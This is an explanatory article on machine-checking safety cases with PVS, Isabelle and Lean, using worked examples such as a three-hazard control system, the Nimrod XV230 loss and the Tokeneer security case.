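# Formal verification of safety cases and the problem of encoding background knowledge

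## What a safety case is and what a machine can check in it

A safety case is an argument, laid out in steps and backed by evidence, for the claim that people can use a system safely enough in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for reactors, railway signals, aircraft and drug pumps, usually before a regulator or a board decides whether the system may go into use. The wider term "assurance case" covers arguments of this kind about any property, such as security. Some computer scientists want to write these arguments in a formal language, one with exact rules, so that a program can check the reasoning. The program can establish that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true of a particular reactor or pump.

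According to John Rushby's *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), early standards specified how engineers should build things, for example by drilling rivet holes rather than punching them. Later standards specified which reviews and analyses to carry out. With a safety case, the developer instead chooses the analyses and has to explain why they are enough. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), Hawkins links this change to disasters including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

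### Claims, argument steps and evidence

Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that an electric kettle is safe enough for a home kitchen. This is the top claim. Nobody can test it directly, so the manufacturer breaks it into subclaims: the kettle will not boil dry, it will not give anyone a shock, and its handle stays cool enough to hold. The inference from these subclaims to the top claim is an argument step. The lowest claims rest on evidence, which consists of tests, analyses or records. The evidence that the kettle will not boil dry might be a log of 10,000 trials in which the cut-off switch worked every time.

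The claim in a safety case applies only to a particular setting, so a case for use in a home kitchen does not cover use in a ship's galley. The manufacturer bears the burden of proof. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), the system is assumed to be unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it isn't.

Engineers usually draw the argument as a diagram, using either Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which comes from the University of York, or Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the firm Adelard. The reference for GSN is the *GSN Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network. In GSN, a claim is a "goal", an item of evidence is a "solution", and a note on how a goal breaks down into smaller goals is a "strategy". Other boxes hold assumptions, justifications and context, such as what "home kitchen"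 means. Arrows with solid heads show what supports what, and arrows with hollow heads lead to the context. CAE calls its parts claims, arguments and evidence. Rushby finds the two notations much alike, except that CAE puts more weight on explaining why each step holds and GSN more on the overall structure.

The text inside the boxes is ordinary English in both. A tidy diagram can still contain a bad argument, and under the GSN standard the reader decides whether the top goal has enough support.

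### Valid, sound, deductive, inductive

Logicians have exact words for the ways an argument can be good. An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) illustrates the difference with the old textbook example: all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is mortal. Now let Socrates be a cat named after the philosopher. The second premise is false, so the argument is unsound, but it is exactly as valid as before. (The conclusion happens to be true as well, cats being mortal, though the argument no longer gives any reason to believe it.)

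A step is deductive if true premises guarantee the conclusion, and inductive if they only make it likely. The top step of the kettle argument is inductive, because a kettle could satisfy all three subclaims and still scald a toddler who pulls it off the counter by the cord.

According to Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments*, a sceptical survey of attempts to formalise safety arguments, most such arguments contain a step like that. They reason that the engineers looked adequately for hazards and every hazard they found is under control, so every hazard is under control. One accident from a hazard nobody thought of refutes the conclusion. Changing the first premise to "all hazards have been identified" makes the step deductive, but Graydon writes that this "would merely relocate the unavoidable induction". The doubt moves from the step to the premise. This is especially important for machine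 checking, because a program can check the new step completely without making the system any safer.

### Three meanings of "formal"

"Formal" is ambiguous here. The proposals in Graydon's survey differ widely in what they would make formal, and Graydon distinguishes three things that people conflate.

A machine can check whether a safety case diagram follows exact rules. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a goal may directly support another goal, but a solution may not be in the context of an "away goal", which is a reference to a goal in another part of the case. A program can find every arrow that breaks such a rule without interpreting the text in the boxes. A diagram can therefore pass even if the reasons it gives are irrelevant to its safety claim.

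Another is using symbols in place of sentences. Thrust reversers redirect an engine's thrust to slow an aircraft after landing. An engineer might claim in English that they are inhibited when the aircraft is not on the ground. In symbols, the claim becomes ¬on_grnd ⇒ ¬threv_en, or "if not on the ground, then reversers not enabled". The engineer still has to explain in English what on_grnd and threv_en stand for.

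The last is using deduction instead of induction. The Socrates argument is deductive even though it is written entirely in English. The argument about hazards is inductive and would still be inductive if it were translated into symbols.

So an argument can be formal in one of these ways and informal in the others. A machine can check that a safety claim follows only if the argument has all three: rules for what counts as a well-formed statement, symbols to apply those rules to, and steps that are meant to be deductive.

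Proof assistants and SMT solvers do the checking. People or AI systems write proofs in a proof assistant, such as PVS, Isabelle or Lean, and the program checks each step. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver automatically decides whether a set of formulas, which can involve concepts such as arithmetic and equality, can all be true together.

To check with a solver whether a conclusion follows, an engineer enters the premises and the denial of the conclusion. For example, to check that the reversers are disabled in the air, the engineer enters the thrust-reverser rule, the premise that the aircraft is in the air, and the statement that the reversers are enabled. The solver reports that these cannot all be true, so the conclusion follows. If the engineer leaves out the premise that the aircraft is in the air, the solver returns a counterexample in which the aircraft is on the ground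 with its reversers enabled.

Replacing the two names with p and q changes neither answer. The solver has no access to the sensor that supplies the value of on_grnd on a real aircraft, so the proof remains valid even if that sensor gives a wrong reading.

### Why anyone wants the machine

The kettle argument is short, but real safety arguments are "typically huge", Rushby writes, and human reasoning may not be able to assess them reliably. Reviewers also tend to look for evidence that confirms the conclusion they expect, and the regulator's reviewers may be the only outsiders who read a custom-built case. The arguments also contain ordinary reasoning mistakes, and Greenwell, Knight and colleagues found enough of them to draw up a taxonomy of the common fallacies.

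A widely cited example is Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft. It caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The most probable cause was fuel that reached a hot air duct. The aircraft had a safety case, which Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the independent inquiry, called "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

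The review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, gives the details. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These included the fire hazard from the duct, number H73. The Ministry of Defence's project team did not read the reports carefully, and later rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of the reports. These failures stemmed from a belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

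Rushby (2013), in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, takes the Nimrod as proof that worries about the review of large cases are justified. Rushby proposes turning as much of the review as possible into calculation, so that people can use their judgement where it is needed instead of on "an essentially clerical task".

The Nimrod example only partly supports machine checking, though. If someone had put the safety case into logic, a program would have rejected the claim that every hazard was under control, because 40% of them were still open. That would have been very useful. But once the project team had entered "Tolerable" against H73, the program would have accepted the entry as a premise. The worst error was a false belief about fuel and hot pipes, which a check of the logic would not have caught.

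Hawkins draws a different lesson from the Nimrod disaster and argues that safety cases need a better process, not new notations or tools. In that process, engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe while there is still time to change the design. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, still calls safety cases "invaluable" but warns against being dazzled by them, having seen GSN drawings that were yards long. Nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrods helped write the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed. That lends weight to Graydon's objection that fewer people will read an argument in formal logic, and that those likely to stop reading are the managers, operators and maintenance engineers who need a safety case most.

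### Logic doubt and epistemic doubt

Rushby distinguishes two kinds of doubt about a safety case, which helps show what a machine can take over. Logic doubt is about whether the conclusion follows from what we think we know. Epistemic doubt is about whether what we think we know about the system, its surroundings and its hazards is true and complete. In the kettle case, whether the three subclaims add up to safety is a matter of logic doubt as long as that step is informal. Once a premise says that these are the only hazards, the toddler raises epistemic doubt about that premise.

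Rushby thinks formal methods can largely eliminate the first kind. If the argument is in a proof assistant, an evaluator can also remove an assumption, rerun the proof and see where it fails.

A safety case differs from a formal verification, which is a machine-checked proof that, say, a piece of software meets its specification. Formal verification generally takes its premises as given and shows that the conclusion follows from them. A safety case must also justify the premises and show that the formal conclusion means in the real world what people take it to mean. Rushby illustrates the difference with the ontological argument, a medieval attempt to prove by logic alone that God exists. He encoded it in the proof assistant PVS, and the proof is formally correct. Few atheists will be persuaded, because they will question the premises and the wording of the conclusion. Readers of a safety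 case should examine both as well.

A safety case also has a wider scope than software verification, which usually stops at correctness, meaning that the program does what its requirements state. A safety case must also address whether those requirements were right, and whether the compiler, operating system and hardware behave in the way the proof relies on. Experience in aviation suggests that most of the danger lies outside correctness. Rushby wrote in 2013 that every software-related incident in commercial aircraft began with imperfect system requirements or with a mismatch between those and the software requirements.

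A proof assistant can represent a whole safety case even if some steps rest on expert judgment. Those steps carry a label like "because an expert says so", with the expert's reasons attached as a comment. The machine tracks what depends on what, and people judge the comments. Rushby's 2015 report separates the machine's work from people's more sharply. Steps from subclaims to a claim should all be deductive, so that a machine can check them. People should weigh the steps from evidence to a claim, and all the uncertainty in the case should be in those steps. Rushby calls this a radical proposal and leaves open whether it is feasible in practice.

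Safety cases are now routine in many industries. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, assessed the UK HPR1000 reactor design by examining the claims, arguments and evidence in its safety case. In Australia, nobody may build or run an offshore oil or gas facility without a safety case in force. SCSC also lists standards and guidance for medical devices, cars, railways, air traffic and defence. The newest candidate is frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues noted that companies and governments were increasingly interested in safety cases for these systems, but that there was little clarity about what one would look like.

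## Translating a safety argument into logic: a worked example

In *Safety Case Notations*, Holloway wrote out a small safety argument in five text formats for engineers who, like Holloway, find GSN diagrams hard to follow. In *Formalism in Safety Cases*, Rushby (2010) translated the same argument into logic and checked it with the proof assistant PVS. The argument concerns a control system with three hazards, H1, H2 and H3. Neither author says what the system controls or what the hazards are, and the proof doesn't depend on these details.

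### The argument in English

In Holloway's prose, the control system is acceptably safe because the developers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated every hazard they identified, and because they built the software to integrity levels that suit those hazards. A higher integrity level requires more documentation, review and testing.

Formal verification shows that H1 cannot occur. H2 would be catastrophic, and the limit for a catastrophic hazard is a probability of one in a million per year. H3 is "major", with a limit of one in a thousand per year. The evidence that both stay below their limits is a fault tree analysis, in which engineers work backwards from the unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The developers also built the primary protection system to integrity level 4 and the secondary one to level 2.

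Rushby rearranges this into four statements:

1. The safety claim is appropriate for this system in this context.
2. A certain set contains all the hazards relevant to the claim.
3. The system handles every hazard in the set, by either eliminating or mitigating it.
4. If the first three statements hold, the system is safe.

### The top-level axiom

The fourth statement becomes the top-level axiom. With c for the claim, s for the system and x for the context, it reads:

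```
appropriate(c, s, x)  AND  (for every h in allhazards(c, s, x): handles(s, h))
IMPLIES  safe(c, s, x)
```

The words "appropriate", "handles" and "safe" are uninterpreted symbols. Like on_grnd in the thrust-reverser example, they have only the meaning that the axioms give them in PVS. This is useful because whatever PVS proves about the symbols holds for any real system that satisfies the axioms. If c, s and x are variables, the axiom becomes a general tactic for safety cases in which one lists the hazards and shows that the system handles each one. The firm Adelard has identified eight such tactics, and in 2010 Rushby left open whether logic can capture all of them.

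Another axiom supplies the list:

```
good_doc(hazard_doc)  IMPLIES  allhazards(c, s, x) = {H1, H2, H3}
```

Rushby could instead have used a test called "ishazard" that picks the true hazards out of all possible ones. The two versions are almost equivalent logically, but the second suggests that a complete catalogue of possible hazards exists, which Rushby denies. The function "allhazards" represents only the list of hazards that people have found. The axiom doesn't establish that this list is complete, because that depends on facts about the world.

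### How an approval becomes an axiom

The name "hazard_doc" stands for a real document, the report of the hazard analysis. "good_doc" means, informally, that the reviewers find a document adequate. The axiom above has the form "if the report is good, then these are the hazards", so by itself it establishes nothing about hazards. Someone has to read the report and, if satisfied, add one more line:

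```
good_doc(hazard_doc)
```

PVS can then derive that H1, H2 and H3 are all the hazards. The first of the four statements works the same way. A document uses precedent, legislation and experience to explain why the safety claim is the right one, and a reviewer's approval of the document yields "appropriate(c, s, x)".

Rushby concedes that these deductions are trivial. They are useful because they record which documents exist, what they support and who judged them adequate. Variants of "good_doc" could distinguish the developers' judgement from the reviewers'.

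However, PVS cannot check whether an approval was careful. QinetiQ signed off the Nimrod safety work without reading any of the reports, and in this scheme its signature would have become an axiom like any other.

Rushby's label "because an expert says so" serves the same purpose as "good_doc". It can justify a list of hazards or connect a theorem to a claim in English, and the argument about H1 requires the second use. A program might prove that a model of the control system never reaches state H1, but an expert still has to say that the model resembles the real system closely enough for the theorem to mean that the developers have eliminated H1.

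*On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments* (Rushby, 2015) counts evidence as a premise once it crosses some threshold of credibility. A reviewer who finds the fault tree fairly convincing must therefore either approve it or not, unless the method also attaches probabilities to premises.

### The rule for H2

The next axioms state when a system handles a hazard by mitigating it:

```
mitigate(s, h)  means  integrity(s, h) ≥ sil(severity(h))
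                  and  fta(s, h) ≤ max_prob(severity(h))

mitigate(s, h)  IMPLIES  handles(s, h)
```

Here "fta" is the probability of the hazard according to the fault tree analysis, and "integrity" is the integrity level to which the developers built the relevant software. "max_prob" and "sil" give the highest probability and the lowest integrity level that the rules allow for a hazard of that severity.

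For H2, PVS reasons as follows:

- The approved hazard report says that H2 is catastrophic.
- The limit for catastrophic hazards is therefore 1/1,000,000, and the required integrity level is 5.
- A reviewer has approved the fault tree document, so the probability of H2 is at most 1/1,000,000.
- A reviewer has approved the integrity document, so the software is at level 5.
- Both conditions hold, so the system mitigates H2 and therefore handles it.

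Similar axioms cover H1 and H3, so the system handles every hazard in the set. Because the claim is also appropriate, the top-level axiom gives "safe(c, s, x)".

Two details changed in the translation from English to logic. Holloway's text has integrity level 4, where Rushby has 5 "in some scale". The proof works with either number, provided the required and achieved levels match. The translation also drops the words "per year", leaving only the number 1/1,000,000. If an engineer mistakenly entered a probability of one in a million per hour, PVS would accept it as meeting the yearly limit, although it amounts to nearly one in a hundred per year.

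The translation also exposed a weakness in the English version. When Rushby (2013) formalized the argument a second time in *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*, it became obvious that the paragraph on integrity levels had little connection with the rest. Holloway never explains in the prose what level 4 has to do with H2. Presumably the fault tree relies on the assumption that the software rarely fails, and level 4 is meant to justify it. The gap is hard to miss when writing the axiom, though a human reader could have noticed it too.

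### Which logic the example needs

A logic for safety cases has to be rich enough to express the argument and simple enough for a program to check without human help. The control-system example uses first-order logic (which has "for every" and "there exists") together with sets and arithmetic. First-order logic is undecidable, meaning no program can determine for every formula whether it follows from given premises.

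This example needs only a small part of it. "For every h in {H1, H2, H3}" is shorthand for three statements, one per hazard. The tool writes these out and fills in the general rules for each hazard, which leaves only "and", "or", "not", equality, uninterpreted symbols and comparisons between numbers. SMT solvers can decide formulas of this kind. Rushby expects real safety cases to be similar, with arguments that are "large, but simple". SMT solvers can often handle large problems too. In 2010 they could often deal with thousands of constraints in seconds, and by 2015 Rushby called problems with millions of terms routine.

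PVS has a richer logic than the example needs and passes the routine work to the SMT solver Yices. Rushby typed in the axioms almost exactly as they appear in the paper, and PVS checked them in seconds.

After the proof, PVS lists the axioms it used. For a fuller version of the example, these were the top-level tactic, the rules for eliminating and mitigating hazards, and the axioms that link severities to probabilities and integrity levels. PVS also lists the approvals on which the proof relies. They cover:

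- the appropriateness of the claim
- the list of hazards and their severities
- the elimination of H1 by formal verification
- the fault tree probabilities of H2 and H3
- the integrity levels of the associated software

A reviewer can see from this list which documents to read most carefully. If a long report in the safety case is not on the list, the proof did not use it.

### Removing an approval

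Suppose a reviewer withdraws approval of the fault tree for H2 by deleting the line "good_doc(H2_fta_doc)". PVS can still prove that the claim is appropriate, that the system handles H1 and H3, and that the software has the integrity level required for H2. But it can no longer prove that the probability of H2 is at most 1/1,000,000, because none of the remaining axioms limits that probability. A solver could set it to one half and make "handles(s, H2)" and "safe(c, s, x)" false without contradicting those axioms. The proof of safety therefore fails, and the reviewer can trace the failure directly to the missing approval.

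The failed proof shows only that safety no longer follows from the axioms. It doesn't show that the system is unsafe, because the axioms include sufficient conditions for safety but no conditions that make a system unsafe.

Deleting the approval of the hazard report does more damage, because PVS then has no list of hazards to go through. It also lacks the severity of H2, so it has no limit to compare with the fault tree's result.

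Rushby calls this kind of exploration "what-if" review. The 2013 paper makes it easier by letting reviewers switch off individual premises. It replaces each premise p with ¬d ⇒ p, where d is a defeater, a recorded reason to doubt p. While d is false, the proof can use p. A reviewer who doubts p sets d to true and runs the proof again without p.

Rushby imagines a review of the control system in which the reviewers worry that H2 and H3 might occur together. The developers add the joint event as a fourth hazard, H23, with a premise that any system which handles H2 and H3 separately also handles H23. The proof succeeds. The reviewers distrust the new premise and switch it off, and the proof fails. The developers then add a different premise, that a similar system has already coped with a similar hazard. The proof succeeds again, until the reviewers decide that the two systems may not be similar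 enough and switch that premise off as well. Finally, the developers argue that the two reasons for confidence are independent and together sufficient. The reviewers accept this and add an axiom that at most one of their two doubts is correct. With that axiom, PVS proves safety.

The proof depends heavily on the final axiom. Suppose the new system runs both protection systems from a single power supply, while the older system had two. Handling H2 and H3 separately would then not protect against a power cut, and the older system's record would be no guide to the new system's safety. Both doubts would be correct and the axiom would be false, but PVS would still report a proof. Even then, the review is useful because it reduces a vague worry to one sentence that an expert on power supplies could examine.

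Switching premises on and off can also leave a set that contradicts itself. A prover can derive anything from contradictory premises, including the claim that the system is safe, so Rushby wants an automatic check for contradictions after each change. The review in this example is invented, so it doesn't show whether real reviewers would work this way or catch more errors if they did. In 2010 Rushby named experiments on the benefits of formalization as the most important task for the future.

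### Classical logic or Toulmin's model

Several pioneers of safety cases took their idea of an argument from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose book *The Uses of Argument* appeared in 1958. Toulmin thought formal logic neglects most of the reasoning people do. According to Verheij, he wanted to show that an argument has about half a dozen kinds of element, whereas logicians distinguish only premises and a conclusion.

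In one of Toulmin's examples, the claim is that Petersen is not a Roman Catholic, and the grounds are that Petersen is a Swede. The warrant, which licenses the step from grounds to claim, is that scarcely any Swedes are Roman Catholics. Statistics on religion in Sweden are the backing for the warrant. The qualifier, "almost certainly", indicates how strong the conclusion is. A rebuttal is an exception, such as Petersen having been born in a Roman Catholic country.

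Rushby regards Toulmin's influence on safety cases as unfortunate, mainly because Toulmin gave up classical logic's separation between the reasoning in an argument and its subject matter. In classical logic, anyone who accepts the premises of a valid argument must accept its conclusion, whatever the argument is about. Toulmin wanted to deal with subjects such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may never agree on the premises. But a safety case is about a system that engineers designed, and Rushby expects reasonable people to agree on its conclusion if the argument is sound. Doubts about the system belong in the premises, where reviewers can examine them without a different logic.

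Toulmin's defenders would answer that the reasoning in a safety case is itself uncertain. Holloway, who wrote the control-system argument, agrees with them on this point. One of the five formats imitates a geometry proof, but it uses "establish" where a geometer would write "prove", because safety arguments are "rarely, if ever, deductive".

Rushby (2017) replies in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance* that if the subclaims merely suggest the claim, an assumption must be missing that would turn the suggestion into a proof. Engineers should state that assumption if they know it, and if they don't, they can't judge how much doubt it leaves. He argues that they should therefore keep adding assumptions until the step is deductive.

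But the list of assumptions may have no end. A metal bar, for example, expands in proportion to its temperature unless something rigid encases it or someone is hammering one end flat. Rushby admits that nobody can be certain of having listed every exception, but he still prefers a deductive step because it signals to reviewers that "this is where we make our stand". As Graydon pointed out about hazards, this only moves the doubt into a premise. The move is worthwhile if reviewers scrutinize an explicit premise more closely than they would a vague step, and an experiment could test whether they do.

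Rushby's other objection is that Toulmin wrote in the 1950s, when an author had only the printed page and had to anticipate every challenge in writing. Rushby argues that a reader with a theorem prover can now challenge the argument directly and see the result. This objection is weaker than it was, because Toulmin's model can run on a computer too. Bex and Prakken's *Toulmin Argumentation Logic* turns it into a formal system in which a warrant is a rule that needs backing and applies unless someone establishes its rebuttal. If someone produces an argument that Petersen was born in a Roman Catholic country, that argument attacks the original one, and the system works out which arguments survive without anyone having to disable a premise by hand.

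Rushby accepts such methods while a safety case is under development. But he thinks that in the finished case, the developers should have settled every credible objection and built the answers into a deductive argument. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) similarly allows inductive steps early on but aims to make them all deductive eventually. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies a looser version, called natural language deductivism, to AI. It aims for logically rigorous arguments in ordinary language, without formal proofs.

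Toulmin's defenders could also point out how much of his model reappears in Rushby's work. Rushby's "good_doc" links a step to reasons outside the logic, much as backing does, and a defeater resembles a rebuttal. In the second PVS version, Rushby labels rules of reasoning AXIOM and statements that rest on evidence POSTULATE, which is close to Toulmin's distinction between warrants and grounds. PVS treats the two labels as synonyms, so the distinction is only for human readers. The two sides agree on more than Rushby's criticism suggests, and differ mainly on whether the machine should process these distinctions or only people should.

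There is little evidence on which approach helps reviewers more. Rushby cites an experiment in which Adelman and colleagues asked people to judge the arguments in made-up magazine articles using Toulmin's model. The results were inconclusive, and the task was very different from reviewing a safety case.

### What kind of statement each axiom is

Logicians call premises about a particular subject "nonlogical axioms", to distinguish them from the rules of logic. Separating the two in the control-system proof shows where its content comes from. A convention is something that a regulator or profession has decided, or that a standard specifies.

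| Statement | Kind |
|---|---|
| If a rule's conditions hold, its conclusion holds | Logic |
| 1/1,000,000 ≤ 1/1,000,000, and 5 ≥ 5 | Arithmetic |
| A system is safe if the claim is appropriate and the system handles every hazard | Convention |
| A catastrophic hazard may have a probability of at most one in a million per year | Convention |
| A catastrophic hazard requires software at integrity level 5 | Convention |
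| A low enough probability and a high enough integrity level count as mitigation | Convention |
| The safety claim is appropriate for this system and context | Judgement about the world |
| H1, H2 and H3 are all the hazards | Judgement about the world |
| H2 is catastrophic | Judgement about the world |
| Formal verification of the model shows that H1 cannot occur in the real system | Judgement about the world |
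| The probability of H2 is at most one in a million per year | Judgement about the world |
| The software relevant to H2 reached integrity level 5 | Judgement about the world |

PVS already includes the logic and the arithmetic. Every axiom an engineer has to write is a convention or a judgement about the world.

Some of the conventions also depend on facts. According to Rushby, testing can measure software failure probabilities down to about one in ten thousand per use. For rarer failures, developers generally rely on integrity levels. But Rushby finds no clear justification for matching a given level to a given failure probability, since the practices behind the high levels mostly aim to make software correct. The mitigation rule for H2 still requires level 5, and PVS applies it as written.

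## Safety cases inside proof assistants: Isabelle and Lean

In Rushby's PVS example, the logic contains a line such as "good_doc(hazard_doc)", while the hazard report and the reviewer's reasons for approving it are outside the logic. Two research groups have tried to bring more of the case into the proof assistant. A group at the University of York built Isabelle/SACM, which keeps the English text, the records of evidence and the proofs in one Isabelle document. Viger, Murphy, Chechik and others at the University of Toronto used Lean to prove that certain kinds of argument step are valid.

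### A safety case as an Isabelle document

An Isabelle file can contain definitions, theorems and proofs with ordinary English between them, and the English can link to the formal parts. Isabelle checks these links whenever someone edits the file and reports an error if a sentence cites a theorem that doesn't exist.

Isabelle/SACM adds commands to Isabelle for writing safety cases. The commands follow the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), an industry standard that covers both GSN and CAE. An engineer uses "Claim" to state a claim, "Inference" to link claims, and "Evidence" to attach a proof or a test record to a claim.

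*Mechanised Assurance Cases with Integrated Formal Methods in Isabelle* (Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues, 2019) explains that the claims themselves stay outside Isabelle's logic because putting them inside would have ruled out informal reasoning. A claim in the tool can therefore be an English sentence, a formula or a mixture. The paper says that assurance cases can "rarely" be fully formalized, while *Integration of formal proof into unified assurance cases with Isabelle/SACM* (Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues, 2021) says "never". Both papers give the same reason: formal methods work on a model, and people have to judge informally whether the model is right.

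Isabelle/SACM offers well-formedness, consistency and traceability. Well-formedness means that every part of the case has the right shape. *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues, 2020, preprint) shows the error messages that Isabelle produces when an engineer leaves out the target of an inference, refers to a claim that doesn't exist, or puts a document where a claim belongs.

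Isabelle checks the consistency of a safety case only in a limited sense. After each edit, it reruns the affected checks and proofs, and an error in one element spreads to every element that refers to it. An engineer who breaks a proof by changing the model will therefore see which parts of the case relied on that proof. But the case could contain both "the door is always locked" and "the door is never locked" in English without causing an error, because Isabelle doesn't interpret the English.

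Traceability means that the file records where each piece of evidence came from. For one proof in the York group's main study, the file lists who wrote the proof (Simon Foster), the software used (Isabelle2019) and the dates of the work (2 to 10 April 2019).

None of this establishes that a claim follows from its subclaims, because "Inference" only records that an engineer thinks so. In SACM, the source of an inference supports its target. But in the group's published code for one requirement, the source is the claim that the system meets the requirement, and the target is the claim that a proof of the formal version exists. This inference runs backwards, from the conclusion to the premise. Most readers will guess what the group meant, but Isabelle reports no error.

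### The Tokeneer study

Tokeneer is a system that controls entry to a secure enclave. To enter, a user presents a card, called a token, and usually a fingerprint. Praxis High Integrity Systems and SPRE Inc. developed the system more than fifteen years before the York study. They specified it in the mathematical notation Z and programmed it in SPARK, a language designed for verification. Tokeneer reached level 5 of the seven assurance levels in the Common Criteria, a standard for evaluating security. Because Tokeneer is a security system, the York group's argument is a security case, but it has the same structure as a safety case.

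Tokeneer has six security requirements. The first is, roughly, that the latch may be unlocked only if the system has a token from a user with valid credentials or from an administrator with the role of guard. The original developers had argued for the requirements only semi-formally. Foster and colleagues rebuilt the specification in Isabelle as a model of more than 3,000 lines, with 60 variables, 38 main operations and 30 invariants (conditions that every operation must preserve).

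The proof of the first requirement works backwards from the unlocked door:

1. Isabelle calculates the conditions under which an operation can turn a locked latch into an unlocked one.
2. Only two operations can do this. One unlocks the door after a user has passed the checks and removed the token, and the other is an administrator's override.
3. An invariant guarantees that a user who has got that far has either a valid fingerprint or a valid authorization certificate.
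4. Other invariants guarantee that an administrator who can use the override is a guard.

The proof needs the invariant in step 3, which the original specification did not contain. The specification's developers knew that some invariants were missing, and had written that adding them "will add little to the assurance of correctness, and is very time consuming". Proof automation had improved greatly by the time of the York study, and Isabelle proved the third and sixth requirements with no manual steps.

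The second requirement is that when the system unlocks the door automatically, the time must be close to the user's permitted entry period. The original developers had proposed a formal version, but it covers only operations during which the system's internal clock does not change. As Foster and colleagues point out, any condition on the time that holds at the start of such an operation trivially holds at the end. They concluded that the formal version was probably wrong, but did not repair it because that would have required talking to the original developers.

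This counts in favour of formal proof, since someone found the problem only by trying to write one. But a person had to see that the result would be empty, because Isabelle accepts theorems about a world in which time stands still.

### Three claims, one theorem

To connect the proofs to the requirements, the York group adapted a pattern from Denney and Pai. The pattern supports the claim "system S meets requirement R" with three subclaims:

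1. People have validated the formal model of S.
2. The formal version of R correctly expresses R.
3. The formal model of S satisfies the formal version of R.

Only the third is a theorem, and the first two usually need manual review. The formal methods supplement to the aviation software standard DO-178C similarly notes that formal methods cannot show that requirements derived during development are correctly defined.

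Tokeneer's sixth requirement shows how much the second subclaim can leave unstated. In English, the configuration data may change only if "an Admin person" is logged on. In the formal version, which is proved in Isabelle, the system's operations leave the configuration unchanged if no administrator's token is present. If someone steals a token and uses it to change the configuration, the theorem remains true but the English requirement arguably fails. A reviewer has to decide whether this difference matters, perhaps by checking how the guards store their tokens.

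The York group verified the specification, so to support the first subclaim, a complete case would also have to show that the detailed design and the SPARK code follow it. Woodcock and colleagues had earlier found problems in the design itself by testing situations that its developers had not anticipated. Foster and colleagues wrote that a change such as a fingerprint check on both sides of the door could fix these problems, but they considered it outside the scope of their study.

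In the Isabelle file, the second subclaim for the first requirement reads "Formalisation of SFR1 by FSFR1 is valid" and is labelled "assumed". This label serves the same purpose as Rushby's "good_doc". A reviewer can search the file for it to list the claims that need to be examined by hand, but the list includes only what the authors remembered to write down. The published code for this requirement contains no separate claim that the model represents the real system, and the tool doesn't flag the omission.

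Isabelle/SACM is also hard to use. Whoever does the proofs has to find the right invariants and know Hoare logic, a set of rules for reasoning about programs. Foster and colleagues also had to translate their GSN diagram into Isabelle by hand. They say that non-experts will need more help, such as a graphical editor or something closer to a word processor. They expect that projects will always need both safety engineers and formal methods experts, and say the critical question is whether the two groups can communicate. Their study doesn't test this, because the people who built the tool also wrote the case. Graydon worries that managers and maintenance engineers will stop reading, which is a real risk with a 3,000-line proof.

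### A decomposition template in Lean

The York tool leaves the step from subclaims to claim as a labelled link, whereas the Toronto group turned it into a theorem. They started from templates. A template is a method for splitting a claim into subclaims, together with a condition under which the split is valid. Someone proves a template correct once, and engineers reuse it.

Engineers can still fill in a valid template wrongly. In *A Lean Approach to Building Valid Model-Based Safety Arguments*, Viger, Murphy and colleagues therefore extended a modelling tool to convert informal claims into Lean statements, split them, and generate a proof that each particular split is correct. They applied it to two safety cases from the literature. They then developed this work into a framework called ForeMoSt and tried it on larger models and on several types of model. ForeMoSt is meant for software engineers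 who don't know formal methods, so it hides as much of the Lean as possible.

The simplest template is domain decomposition, which Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025) set out in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*. It applies to claims of the form "every x in the set S has property P". Suppose the claim is that the kettle's cut-off switch works at every water level from 0 to 1.7 litres. The engineer chooses smaller sets X₁, …, Xₙ, such as the levels from 0 to 0.5 litres, 0.5 to 1 and 1 to 1.7, and each subclaim says that everything in one of these sets has property P. The subclaims entail the parent claim if

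```
S ⊆ X₁ ∪ X₂ ∪ … ∪ Xₙ
```

In words, the smaller sets together must cover all of S. They may overlap, and they may include things outside S. Without the Toronto group's surrounding definitions, the theorem and its proof take only a few lines of Lean:

```
theorem split {U : Type} {n : Nat}
    (S P : U → Prop) (X : Fin n → U → Prop)
    (complete  : ∀ x, S x → ∃ i, X i x)
    (subclaims : ∀ i x, X i x → P x) :
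    ∀ x, S x → P x := by
  intro x hx
  obtain ⟨i, hi⟩ := complete x hx
  exact subclaims i x hi
```

Here "S x" means that x belongs to S. The line "complete" is the covering condition, and "subclaims" is the assumption that all the subclaims are true. The last three lines are the proof. By the covering condition, any x in S belongs to at least one of the smaller sets, say number i. Subclaim i is that everything in that set has property P, so x has it too. Since x could be anything in S, the parent claim follows.

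If the engineer had written the last range as 1.2 to 1.7 litres, "complete" would be false, since a level of 1.1 litres would be in none of the ranges. The engineer could not prove "complete" in Lean and so could not use the theorem.

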